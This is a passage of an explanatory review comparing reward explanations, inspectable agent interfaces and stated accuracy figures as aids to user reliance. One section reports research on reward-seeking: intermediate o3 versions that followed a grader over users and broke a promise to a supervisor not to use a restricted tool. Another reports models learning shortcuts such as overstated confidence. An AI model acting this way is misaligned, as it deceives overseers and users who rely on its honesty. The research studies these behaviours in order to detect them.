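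*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways of explaining rewards of different complexity. Giving people direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity. But giving them all or nearly all of the information also increased their workload, and rewards with more features were harder to understand. The next best method was grouping related features into broader ones. For complex rewards, this lowered the workload and people rated the explanations more favourably.

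Sanneman and colleagues then studied how much detail such groupings should keep. In one experiment, participants had to find a rewarding path across a grid of 25 squares, each with its own reward value. They saw a heat map that combined the squares into between one and eight regions. The researchers produced the regions with the information bottleneck, a method that looks for the grouping *Z* with the highest value of

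*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − *β* × *I*(*X*; *Z*)

Here *X* is the original squares and *Y* is the reward. The first term measures how much information the grouping preserves about the reward, and the second measures its complexity, which is how much information it preserves about the squares. A higher *β* penalizes complexity more and so produces fewer, larger regions. Some participants instead saw groupings that ignored the reward, such as vertical strips, so that the researchers could compare good and bad groupings of the same complexity.

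Fifty-one people took part in the grid experiment and 47 in a second one, in which the reward depended on colour. On a grid with random reward values, people understood the reward much less well when the regions were a poor guide to it. The correlation between the regions' error and people's understanding was −0.83 for feature ranking and −0.68 for best demonstration. More complex maps also came with a higher workload on this grid (a correlation of 0.53), but on a grid where the reward changed smoothly from square to square, that correlation was only 0.23 and not statistically significant. In the colour experiment, better groupings improved people's rankings but not their paths, perhaps because the colour displays were harder to read.

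A developer could use this method to reduce 30 reward terms to a few bars, but the choice of groups affects what users learn. If the company's display combined battery use and risk to pedestrians as "operating costs", customers would understand it easily but not see how the robot treats pedestrians.

At the other extreme, a developer could show only the total expected reward. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) included this option in an experiment in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. The 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a goal, on a map where some objects were dangerous. The software ensured that every first-round prediction was wrong, so participants had to learn from the explanation what the agent was avoiding. The table shows their results in the next two rounds.

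| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Participants who called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about what influenced the route | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| Average *Q* of each route | 66.7% | 47.6% |
| Heat map of *Q* | 63.2% | 31.6% |
| None | 55.0% | – |

The average *Q* might be 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down, which confirms that the agent prefers going up but doesn't explain why. The sentences named the source of the reward, for example by warning that one route passed near dangerous blue obstacles. With about 20 people in each group, the sentences led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, but not than the other explanations. Participants were, however, significantly more likely to call the sentences useful than the average *Q* or the heat map. The experiment cannot show that the average *Q* alone fails to improve people's predictions, but it gives developers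 little reason to choose it.

The sentences were easier to use than numbers but less faithful to the agent. Alabdulkarim and colleagues generated them with additional models, each of which learned how strongly one kind of reward influenced a situation. A simple combination of these models predicted the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time when at least one influence was strong. Reward bars do not have this problem because they show the numbers the agent itself uses.

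### Comfort and reliance

All of these experiments tested understanding, and several also recorded something related to comfort. None reported whether people followed an agent's good advice and rejected its bad advice.

| Study | Test of understanding | Closest measure to comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Describing the agent and predicting its moves | None reported |
| Septon and colleagues | Identifying the agent's priorities | Confidence in answers and satisfaction with the explanation |
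| Sanneman and Shah | Several tests of reward understanding | Workload and ratings of the explanation |
| Sanneman and colleagues | Ranking features and choosing a path | Workload |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Predicting the agent's route | Satisfaction and trust |

These measures suggest that showing users the reward does little for their comfort and can reduce it. In the driving study by Septon and colleagues, people who saw reward bars gave better answers than those who did not, but were no more confident or satisfied. In the Pacman study, average satisfaction was 4.93 out of 7 for the group that saw random scenes without bars, and between 5.34 and 5.39 for the other three groups, one of which saw videos of important decisions, also without bars. Sanneman and Shah found that the fullest explanations required the most effort.

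Alabdulkarim and colleagues came closest to asking about appropriate reliance. They asked participants whether the explanations let them judge when to trust the agent and when not to. The sentence explanations had the highest average rating on every question except this one. Participants could predict the agent's route fairly well without feeling any better able to decide when to depend on it.

Reward bars could still improve reliance because they describe a single decision, unlike a general statement of what the agent optimises. If the robot's display shows almost no safety penalty for a street that the customer knows is dangerous, the customer can reject that route and accept the others. To find out whether people do this, researchers would have to include some bad recommendations and show the bars to only half of the participants. Trust and agreement are not difficult to measure. In *Value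 Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), 24 students worked with an agent on search missions that involved choosing between saving health and saving time. The students rated their trust after each site, and the researchers recorded whether they had agreed with the agent's recommendation.

### Reward Reports

A developer could also explain the reward in a document. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues proposed that developers of reinforcement learning systems write Reward Reports. A companion paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), presents them as a form of software documentation.

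The white paper discusses four kinds of design choice: how far the system's planning extends, what it is rewarded for, what information it leaves out, and whether several agents learn together. It also covers the risks these choices bring, including reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Its examples come from social media recommendations, transport and energy infrastructure, where a system's decisions affect many people who never see its controls.

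A document of this kind could include things that a set of bars leaves out, such as why the delivery company chose its safety weight, which other weights it considered and what happened in trials. This would be most useful to regulators, journalists and large customers, since few people who order groceries would read it. The white paper also discusses systems that keep learning or that developers repeatedly retrain. A description of their reward could soon be out of date, so someone would have to keep updating it.

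Reward Reports are a proposal, and no experiment has yet shown that they change how people rely on a system. They also work only if developers can describe what they reward, which has become harder with current AI models.

### Rewards in current AI models

The rewards for AI models that write text and code can rarely be written as a short formula. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. The second model then scores each new answer, and that score is the reward. The model's standards are encoded in a very large number of learned parameters, which nobody can read as a list of priorities.

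Other developers use written criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a separate list of weighted criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. It labels some criteria as essential, such as critical facts and safety checks, and others as important or optional, and lists common mistakes. A person can read any one of these lists, but a booking agent trained on 50,000 requests might have 50,000 of them. A summary such as "we reward accurate and complete answers" would leave out the trade-offs users wanted to know about. Models trained this way also usually lack separate estimates for each part of the expected reward, so a developer cannot simply show them as bars.

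Even a short, exact reward formula may mislead users. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, found that experts write reward functions to suit the learning algorithm they are using. In their version of the survival game Crafter, Alabdulkarim and colleagues gave an agent 50 points for finding a diamond and between −1 and 1 for its other achievements. They made the diamond reward large to focus the agent's exploration during training, but a user who saw the numbers might conclude that they thought a diamond was worth 50 times as much as anything else. Specialists also have trouble interpreting reward functions. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that it is hard to tell whether even a fully specified reward function correctly expresses what a person wants.

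The most serious objection is that an agent may learn to pursue something other than its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Anyone shown this reward would have expected the agent to go to the coin wherever it was.

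Højmark and colleagues studied what they call reward-seeking, a similar problem in language models. During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. The model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, even if its users or developers would want something else. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a good grader rewards what people want, so a model that seeks reward behaves the same way as one that tries to do what people want.

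To separate the motives, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users who preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The documents did not describe AI models acting on these preferences, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated:

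Grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users do not − how often it uses that style when users prefer it and the grader does not

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and the method correctly identified which was which on short programming tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions tended to follow the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader was compared with users or with OpenAI's leadership. The model's preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

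Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who valued honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who valued finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
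|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

These were intermediate versions of a model, not the one OpenAI released, and the findings apply only to the kinds of task tested. Newer models show related signs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, mentions that Anthropic detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. This awareness does not show that the model acts to please the grader.

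Reward-seeking makes a published reward less useful to people who work with the finished product. A developer might truthfully say that it rewards a booking agent for honest reports. But if the agent is honest only because it expects a grader to check, it may behave differently with a traveller it doesn't think is a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that models could learn other goals that are closely related to reward but distinct from it. The published reward would be accurate in each case, but users would also need to know what the agent had learned from it.

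### What users can still learn from the reward

People who favour disclosure can reply that the o3 results show how much the grader matters. Whether the later version kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about the grader's preferences. A user who knew that a real grader rewarded finished tasks even when the agent had lied would have good reason to check the agent's claims. To give users that reason, developers would need to disclose both what they intended to reward and what their graders reward in practice, including any known mistakes.

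*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) introduced measures of how strongly a learned reward model responds to particular features of an answer, including features its developers did not want to reward. A developer could use these measures to tell users that its reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, for example, even though no formula contains a term for confidence.

The reward can also help predict an agent's behaviour outside its training tasks. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models' behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and the improvements persisted when testers tried to undermine them. What developers reward evidently affects behaviour well beyond the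 situations they train on, although the study does not show that a model will pursue its reward exactly.

A performance score can't replace a description of what an agent is rewarded for. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four test environments in which language models learned undesirable shortcuts, such as overstating their confidence in their answers. In some cases the models' normal scores stayed the same or improved while the shortcuts became more common. Users who saw only the scores would have had no reason to become more careful, but a description of the reward might have alerted them to the incentive.

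Knowing what a current AI model was rewarded for helps users anticipate likely problems more than it helps them predict particular actions. A traveller who learns that a booking agent's developer rewarded completed purchases cannot work out which flight the agent will choose next, but does have a reason to compare its prices with those on another site before paying. That reason holds even if the agent learned to pursue something slightly different from what was rewarded.

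## The case for letting users inspect and correct the work itself

A traveller who compares an agent's prices with those on another site is inspecting its work. Advocates of inspectability argue that the check itself protects the traveller, whatever prompted it. People depend on one particular booking, and if the agent has chosen the wrong airport, its success on 98 of the last 100 trips doesn't help. The traveller can see the mistake in the itinerary, but not in a success rate or a description of the reward.

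Users also know things that developers can't test for. A grader might approve a hotel with steep stairs, but the traveller knows that her father uses a wheelchair. She can also recognise a ticket for the wrong day without knowing whether the agent has learned to satisfy its grader, the problem that Højmark and colleagues studied.

Inspecting the work is more useful when users can also correct it. A score can only help someone decide whether to use a result, but a person who sees a wrong date can fix it and keep the rest. Corrections matter most in long tasks, where later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. If a traveller notices that the agent has booked the wrong arrival date before it goes on to book three hotels, she has to change one booking instead of four.

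Some mistakes are also hard to detect from the final result alone. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of data science agents in which up to 27% of failures damaged the underlying data while the result looked correct.

### Seeing the work and changing it

A developer can let users see how an agent works without letting them change anything. A music service might explain that it recommended a song because three friends like the band, but give the listener no way to reduce the weight of those friends' tastes. In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, Bostandjiev and colleagues (2012) tested inspection and control separately in an online experiment with a program that recommended music to people based on their Facebook friends' tastes. They varied whether participants could see where the recommendations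 came from, and whether participants could adjust the weight given to particular friends or to music they already liked. Inspection and control both made participants feel that they understood the system and could influence it, and both increased their satisfaction.

That is good evidence about comfort but weaker evidence about reliance, because a music recommendation has no correct answer, so participants had no errors to catch.

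In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test and chose whether to use a statistical model that was imperfect but better than most people's judgement. They were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. How much they could adjust the forecasts had little effect on their choice.

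This last finding is evidence against the view that people want control in order to correct mistakes, because a person who is allowed to change a forecast by only a few points cannot fix a bad one. The participants did better because they used the model, not because they improved it. A little control made them willing to rely on a model worth relying on, but it might also make people willing to rely on a poor one.

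### Deciding how much to show

More detail does not always help. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, asked 100 people to try the E-meter, a program that estimated the mood of whatever they wrote. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text, while the other also coloured each word by how positive or negative the program rated it. Everyone used both versions, half starting with each. Participants expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours distracted them and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about how the program worked.

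The participants may have been right to think less of the program. Its estimates were off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and it scored each word separately, so it could count "happy" as a good sign in "not happy". The colours made such weaknesses easier to see. After a second study, Springer and Whittaker suggested "progressive disclosure", in which designers begin with simplified feedback that hides possible errors while people learn how a system works, and offer more detail later. This may suit a mood gauge, where a mistake does no harm, but with an agent that spends money, hiding early errors would make users more comfortable just when they are deciding how closely to check it.

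Designers can also let users choose which details to see. Vered, Howe and colleagues tested this in a paper in the workshop collection *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Thirty-six students planned surveillance missions with uncrewed vehicles. An agent proposed two plans, and the students had to pick the better one or reject both. They could look at the facts the agent had used, the conclusions it drew from them, and its predictions. In one version they opened whichever of these they wanted, and in the other they went through them in a fixed order.

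Participants who chose what to read took about 15% less time than those given a fixed order (*p* = 0.04) and rated their trust in the agent higher, at 4.04 compared with 3.66 (*p* = 0.01). Their performance scores averaged 55.0%, compared with 50.6% for the fixed order, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.31). Information on demand saved time without any sign of harm, but it raised trust more clearly than it improved decisions. People who choose what to read may also skip the one fact that would have made them reject a plan, a risk that a small study might not reveal. A fixed order at least shows them that fact.

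### Following a spreadsheet agent step by step

Most of these early systems gave advice, but a spreadsheet agent changes the user's own file, often with formulas that affect hundreds of cells. Sabouri and colleagues built PISTA, a Microsoft Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that will affect later steps. At each pause it explains what it did and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or continue. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original so the user can compare them.

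Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, completed one task with PISTA and a similar one with an ordinary version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The tasks involved things like calculating prices and removing duplicate entries, and each had five requirements.

| Average result | With PISTA | With the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
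| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per prompt | 13 | 28 |

The clearest benefit of PISTA was that participants understood the agent's work better. Their explanations of what the agent had done and why covered significantly more with PISTA (*p* = 0.015). They also found it significantly easier to identify the agent's changes, felt more in control, and could correct the agent with much shorter instructions. Twelve of the 16 felt more ownership of the finished spreadsheet.

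The evidence that participants caught more errors is weak. They detected about one extra problem for every three sessions, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. The count also includes problems that PISTA itself flagged. Several participants described mistakes they would otherwise have missed, and one said that a correct result depended on going back to look. Yet the finished spreadsheets were about equally good, and nearly half of the requirements remained unmet with either version.

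Participants nevertheless said they trusted PISTA more. One was not worried about its changes because they could verify each step. Another trusted it enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Sabouri and colleagues see this trust as well founded because it came from watching the work. But if being able to check makes people feel safe enough to check less, some of the benefit is lost. Because the results were so similar, the extra trust could also have been misplaced.

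Sabouri and colleagues conclude from these findings that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work will not be enough. The experiment did not test this directly, because the ordinary version gave users only a summary, which is a weak form of review after the fact. An agent that finished the task and then showed every formula with its explanation might have done as well as PISTA, with fewer interruptions.

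### Taking over from an agent on a phone

Users of an agent that works in the background may want to check on it only now and then. *DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches several apps on a phone and writes a report, for example on which delivery service can have an order ready first. A dashboard lists the parts of the task and shows the screens the agent has visited. The user can take over at any time, and the agent stops automatically at payments and other sensitive screens. Each important fact in the report links to a screenshot of its source.

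Working alone, the agent reached the right screens in 77% of 22 test tasks. When 22 people used it, they intervened in about a third of the tasks, usually once or twice. Most interventions (62.5%) corrected an error, such as the agent's mishandling of an unexpected pop-up. Another 12.5% came when the agent had gone wrong but could have recovered without help. A takeover button therefore lets people fix mistakes, but also interrupt unnecessarily. The study did not measure how many mistakes users missed.

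In tasks that involved several apps, participants rated their confidence in the result at 4.54 out of 5 with the agent and 4.00 when they searched by hand (*p* = 0.011). But the accuracy of what they found was not reliably different (*p* = 0.605). The agent was still worth having, because it lowered the average workload rating from 4.4 to 1.2. Participants' higher confidence may have come from seeing the sources or from having done less work.

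Bian and colleagues also found that their agent produced more complete and accurate reports than two other agents on tasks across several apps. But the other agents differed from theirs in how they planned, remembered and read the screen, as well as in what they showed users. To measure the dashboard's effect, the researchers would have needed to test the same agent without it.

In interviews with another 13 people, 12 said the most valuable features were the view of the agent's progress and the ability to take over. One liked being able to "let the agent run on its own, and only occasionally check" that it was on track. Several said they worried less about depending on the agent because they knew they could take back control. Like the forecasters who could adjust a model only slightly, they valued having control even when they rarely used it.

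In the interviews, people quickly spotted mistakes in apps they knew, but in unfamiliar apps they had to study the record of the agent's actions to find where it had gone wrong. This limits what inspection can do, because people are least able to check work they do not know how to do themselves, and agents are often most useful for that work.

### When users want an agent to stop and ask

Researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University studied how much of an agent's work people want to see. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, first examined existing agents that click and type on a user's behalf, and interviewed eight designers, engineers and researchers about them. They then observed 20 people using what appeared to be an agent, though a researcher was secretly carrying out the instructions. Liang, Barik and colleagues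 (2025), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, report that each 90-minute session included six tasks, in which participants booked a holiday rental or shopped online. The researchers deliberately included errors, unclear instructions and risky actions.

Participants in an Apple study wanted to know what the agent was doing but did not want to supervise every click, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple study finds users want AI agents that explain themselves*. They wanted more explanation on unfamiliar websites and faster work on routine tasks. When several options fitted their request, they preferred the agent to ask. They were most insistent on confirming purchases, changes to payment details and messages to other people. They quickly lost trust when the agent made an assumption without telling them.

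Mobile Marketing Reads also reports that trust depended less on accuracy than on transparency and on whether the agent seemed to be doing what the user wanted. The study can't establish this, because every participant encountered planned errors and no group used a more accurate agent for comparison. The participants' comments are better evidence of when people want to be consulted than of how they would weigh a clear explanation against a lower error rate.

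The list of design features that Cheng and colleagues compiled includes almost no performance metrics. It has previews of the agent's next action, ways to pause the agent or undo a step, and signs of how uncertain it is, but not its overall success rate. The researchers drew the list from existing products, their own ideas and the interviews, so the absence may reflect what designers think about rather than what users need.

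### The cost of looking

Inspecting an agent's work takes time, and on a long task it can take more time than the agent saves. If an agent takes 400 actions to arrange a complicated trip and the traveller spends ten seconds checking each one, she will need more than an hour, which is longer than it takes her to book an ordinary trip herself.

Grouping the actions into larger steps reduces the work but makes each step harder to check. When eight people tried an early version of Sabouri and colleagues' spreadsheet agent, very small steps interrupted their work, and steps that combined many operations were difficult to verify. Even with the finished version, only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas and cells, although the study was about checking an agent's work. Ordinary users in a hurry would probably use it less often.

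Earlier research that Sabouri and colleagues review suggests why. People tend to accept an AI's answer when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. A visible plan can also mislead users if it is plausible but wrong. Interfaces that make people think before accepting an answer can reduce over-reliance, but people prefer less demanding interfaces, even though they perform worse with them. If developers choose the design users like best, users may therefore catch fewer mistakes.

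Some people have reasons other than effort for not inspecting an agent's work. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions that could remember past conversations, act on a schedule and use tools. Nine considered the agent a romantic partner. Two of the women tried to respect their companion's privacy. One went to considerable trouble to connect hers to email so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters, and the other rarely interfered with what hers wrote in its diary.

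These women kept some control over their agents. The woman who left the diary alone asked for changes after her companion revealed her occupation in a forum post. Another let her agent act freely but had it ask before spending money, and a third removed her agent's permission to edit files after it damaged some on her computer. Feng and colleagues therefore propose "protective visibility". Users need not read everything an agent writes, but they should always be able to inspect and correct what it records about them and any action that affects the outside world, such as purchases, public posts and messages to other people. This matters in the case of the email account, because real people received the letters its owner had chosen not to read.

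The proposal could apply to other agents, even though the ten women are an unusual group and few people will feel that a travel agent deserves privacy. It would still give users less to read and keep the most consequential actions in view. It also fits what participants in the Apple study wanted to confirm.

A correction may also fail to last. Feng and colleagues examined the code of 12 open-source projects and found that some enforce a user's refusal while others only tell the model about it. The companion N.E.K.O waits longer before its next invitation if the user declines a game. The assistant GAIA instructs its model not to repeat an offer the user has declined, so the refusal holds only if the model complies. The user cannot tell the difference from the conversation. Someone who tells a booking agent never to use a certain airline would need to know whether the software enforces that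 rule or only passes it to the model, and one correct itinerary would not show this.

### Using scores to decide what to inspect

If users can't check everything, they need some way to decide what to check. Supporters of performance metrics can reply that this is what a score is for. The average benefit of checking a result is:

Benefit of checking = (1 − *p*) × *d* × *s* − *c*

Here *p* is the agent's success rate, *d* is the share of bad results that the check catches, *s* is the amount saved by catching one, and *c* is the cost of the check. In the earlier booking example, a check cost 10 dollars and catching a bad booking saved 260 dollars, which is the 300-dollar loss minus the 40 dollars for booking again. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, checking is worthwhile if it catches more than about 38% of bad bookings.

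Inspectability and performance metrics therefore complement each other. A good display can raise *d* by making mistakes easier to see, and lower *c* by making the check quicker. Letting people repair one part of a booking raises *s*, because they don't have to start again. But none of these improvements gives the user *p*, which performance metrics can supply. The formula also helps explain why people want to confirm purchases and messages even when an agent is usually right, since a mistake that is hard to undo makes *s* large.

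A breakdown by type of task, which the pathologists also wanted, can show where to look. Suppose a company's staff take 100 trips. Eighty are simple return journeys, which the agent books correctly 99% of the time, and 20 have several stops, which it books correctly 80% of the time. Its overall success rate is 95.2%. With the same costs as before and checks that catch every mistake, the company can expect these totals:

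| What the company checks | Bad bookings missed | Total cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 1,440 |
| Every trip | 0 | 1,192 |
| Only trips with several stops | 0.8 | 600 |

If the company knew only the overall rate, it would check every trip. The separate rates show that it can skip the simple ones and halve its costs. A reliable confidence score for each booking could let it check even fewer.

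Advocates of inspectability can accept this and still argue that the score is secondary. The company can use it to focus on trips with several stops, but somebody has to read those itineraries to find the four bad ones. The savings also depend on people responding to the figures as the calculation assumes. The spreadsheet user checked less thoroughly because PISTA had made checking possible, not because of evidence about how often PISTA was right.

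## Whether a stated accuracy figure improves reliance

A published success rate saves people money only if they act on it. Researchers have tested two predictions about how people respond to one. Advocates of performance metrics expect a traveller to check an agent's bookings more closely when she learns that it often fails. A sceptic would expect the number to change how willing she is to use the agent in general, but not to make her better at spotting its mistakes.

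### An early test with film recommendations

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, asked 78 users of MovieLens, a website that recommends films, to imagine that they had a free evening and that the site had recommended a film. Each user saw 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go and see the film. The explanation that MovieLens had predicted the user's own ratings correctly 80% of the time in the past came second, with an average of 5.19. A simple bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film came first with 5.25, and recommendations without any explanation averaged about 4.5.

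A record of past success was one of the most persuasive things the site could show. But the users never watched the films, so the ratings don't show whether the record led them to films they would enjoy. It would probably have made a poor recommendation more attractive too.

The MovieLens figure also had the advantage of showing how well the site had done for that particular user, whereas a developer's published test results usually come from other people's tasks.

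### Expectations before and after the first mistakes

People usually have some idea of how good an agent is before they use it. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, while an automated aid gave its own verdict. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. They kept more of their trust when the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, even when it did not deserve that trust.

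A published success rate might help with both problems. New users could learn from it to expect mistakes, and later they could use it to see that a few mistakes do not make an aid useless. If an aid is right 90% of the time, about 41% of users will see at least one error in its first five answers. Users who know the rate have less reason to give up on the aid after an early error.

### The same advice with different labels

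Yin and colleagues tested how much a stated accuracy figure affects people in three large experiments. In the first, 1,994 people did the speed-dating task described earlier for 40 real dates. They read about a speed dater and the person he or she met, including how the speed dater had rated that person's attractiveness, sincerity and intelligence. They then made their own prediction and saw the model's.

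Some people received no information about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases, and they saw a reminder with every prediction. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that achieved these accuracies on 500 test cases but made identical predictions for the 40 speed dates in the experiment. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from what they were told about the model's accuracy.

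During the first 20 predictions, people who saw a label of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure. The label explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer (an eta squared of 0.061) and 4.9% of the variation in how much they said they trusted the model. People who saw no figure behaved much like those who saw 60% or 70%. Most differences among these three groups, and between the 90% and 95% groups, were too small to detect, so people seem to have sorted the figures roughly into high and ordinary.

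Participants then learned how many of the first 20 speed dates they and the model had predicted correctly. The model's score was always 80%. Over the next 20 predictions, the label explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching. Its effect was still statistically significant, but there was no longer a measurable difference in behavior between people shown a 70% label and those shown 90% or 95%.

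Some participants earned 10 cents for every correct final answer, on top of a flat payment of $1.50. The bonus made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model. Yin and colleagues caution that higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might have an effect.

The other two experiments varied how well the model did in front of the participants.

| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy in the first half | Effect of stated accuracy in the second half |
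|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Small but significant |
| Second, poor model | 757 in both parts | 60% or 90% | 55% | Not detectable |
| Second, perfect model | | 60% or 90% | 100% | Significant |
| Third | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Substantial at every level of observed accuracy |

The results of the second and third experiments appear to conflict on what happens after people see a model perform badly. Yin and colleagues suspect that the difference between 60% and 90% was too small to have a detectable effect at that point, while the difference between 50% and 90% was large enough.

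The third experiment also tested the effect of observed accuracy directly. All six groups saw the same predictions in the second half, but people who had seen the model do better in the first half switched to its answers more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. People therefore took account of both the stated accuracy and their own experience.

In the first experiment, however, people followed the model more after learning its score, even if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then seen it achieve only 80%. If they had mainly been comparing the model's score with its stated accuracy, they should have followed it less. Yin and colleagues found the results more consistent with people comparing its score with their own. Only 3.4% of participants had done at least as well as the model in the first half, so nearly everyone had just learned that it had outperformed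 them.

The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read that the model was 90% accurate but saw it score 55% did not follow it more, even when their own score was below 55%. Their disappointment with the model may have outweighed its better score.

### Why following a model more can be a mistake

The speed-dating experiments show that people respond to accuracy figures, but not that the figures help them rely on a model appropriately. Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction depends on whether the model was right, so someone who switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one raised both.

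In the second experiment, before receiving any feedback, people told the model was 90% accurate followed it more than people told it was 60% accurate. This happened both when the model was always right and when it was right only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

In the first experiment, the higher labels probably led to more correct answers. The model was right 80% of the time and nearly everyone was less accurate, so most people would have benefited from following it more. But the labels that helped most, 90% and 95%, overstated the model's accuracy on these tasks. The 60% label accurately described one model's test results, and it probably led people to give fewer correct answers.

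### Exposing a bad adviser

A stronger test of disclosure is whether it protects people from an agent that does worse than they would alone. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with advice from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. The 545 participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants had to identify the one telling the truth.

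Each participant read five transcripts and made a guess about each. They then saw the AI's guesses and decided whether to keep their own or switch. Bhattacharya and colleagues had chosen the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Half the participants learned this score before making their final choices, and the rest knew only that an AI had read the same transcripts. A correct final answer on a randomly chosen transcript earned $3.

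| AI's accuracy | Accuracy disclosed | Correct first guesses | Switched to the AI's guess | Correct final guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

Switches here are a share of all transcripts, so these rates are not comparable with the switch fraction that Yin and colleagues used.

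Without a stated accuracy figure, people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether the AI was good or bad. When the figure was disclosed, they switched significantly less often for the two weaker advisers, with no significant drop for the best one. This change is in the direction that appropriate reliance requires.

The effect on correct answers is less clear. Among people who did not know that the worst adviser was right only 20% of the time, accuracy fell significantly, by 4.6 percentage points, after they consulted it. Among those who did know, it changed by no more than half a point. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the loss. But both groups finished with about 25% correct, because the group without disclosure had happened to start with more correct guesses. That group therefore also had more correct guesses to abandon by switching to a bad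 adviser. The fall in switching is better evidence of a benefit than the final scores.

With the middle adviser, people who were told its accuracy had a final score of 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for people who weren't. Part of that difference existed before they saw the advice, and neither group's score changed significantly afterwards. With the best adviser, people gained about ten points whether or not they knew its accuracy.

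### What people already believed about the AI

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute these results to participants' expectations. People who had not learned the AI's accuracy typically thought it had been right about three of the five transcripts, or 60%, whichever adviser they had. Smaller groups gave the same estimate when they were asked before seeing any of the AI's guesses and offered a reward for being correct. People who expected the AI to be more accurate switched to its guesses more often.

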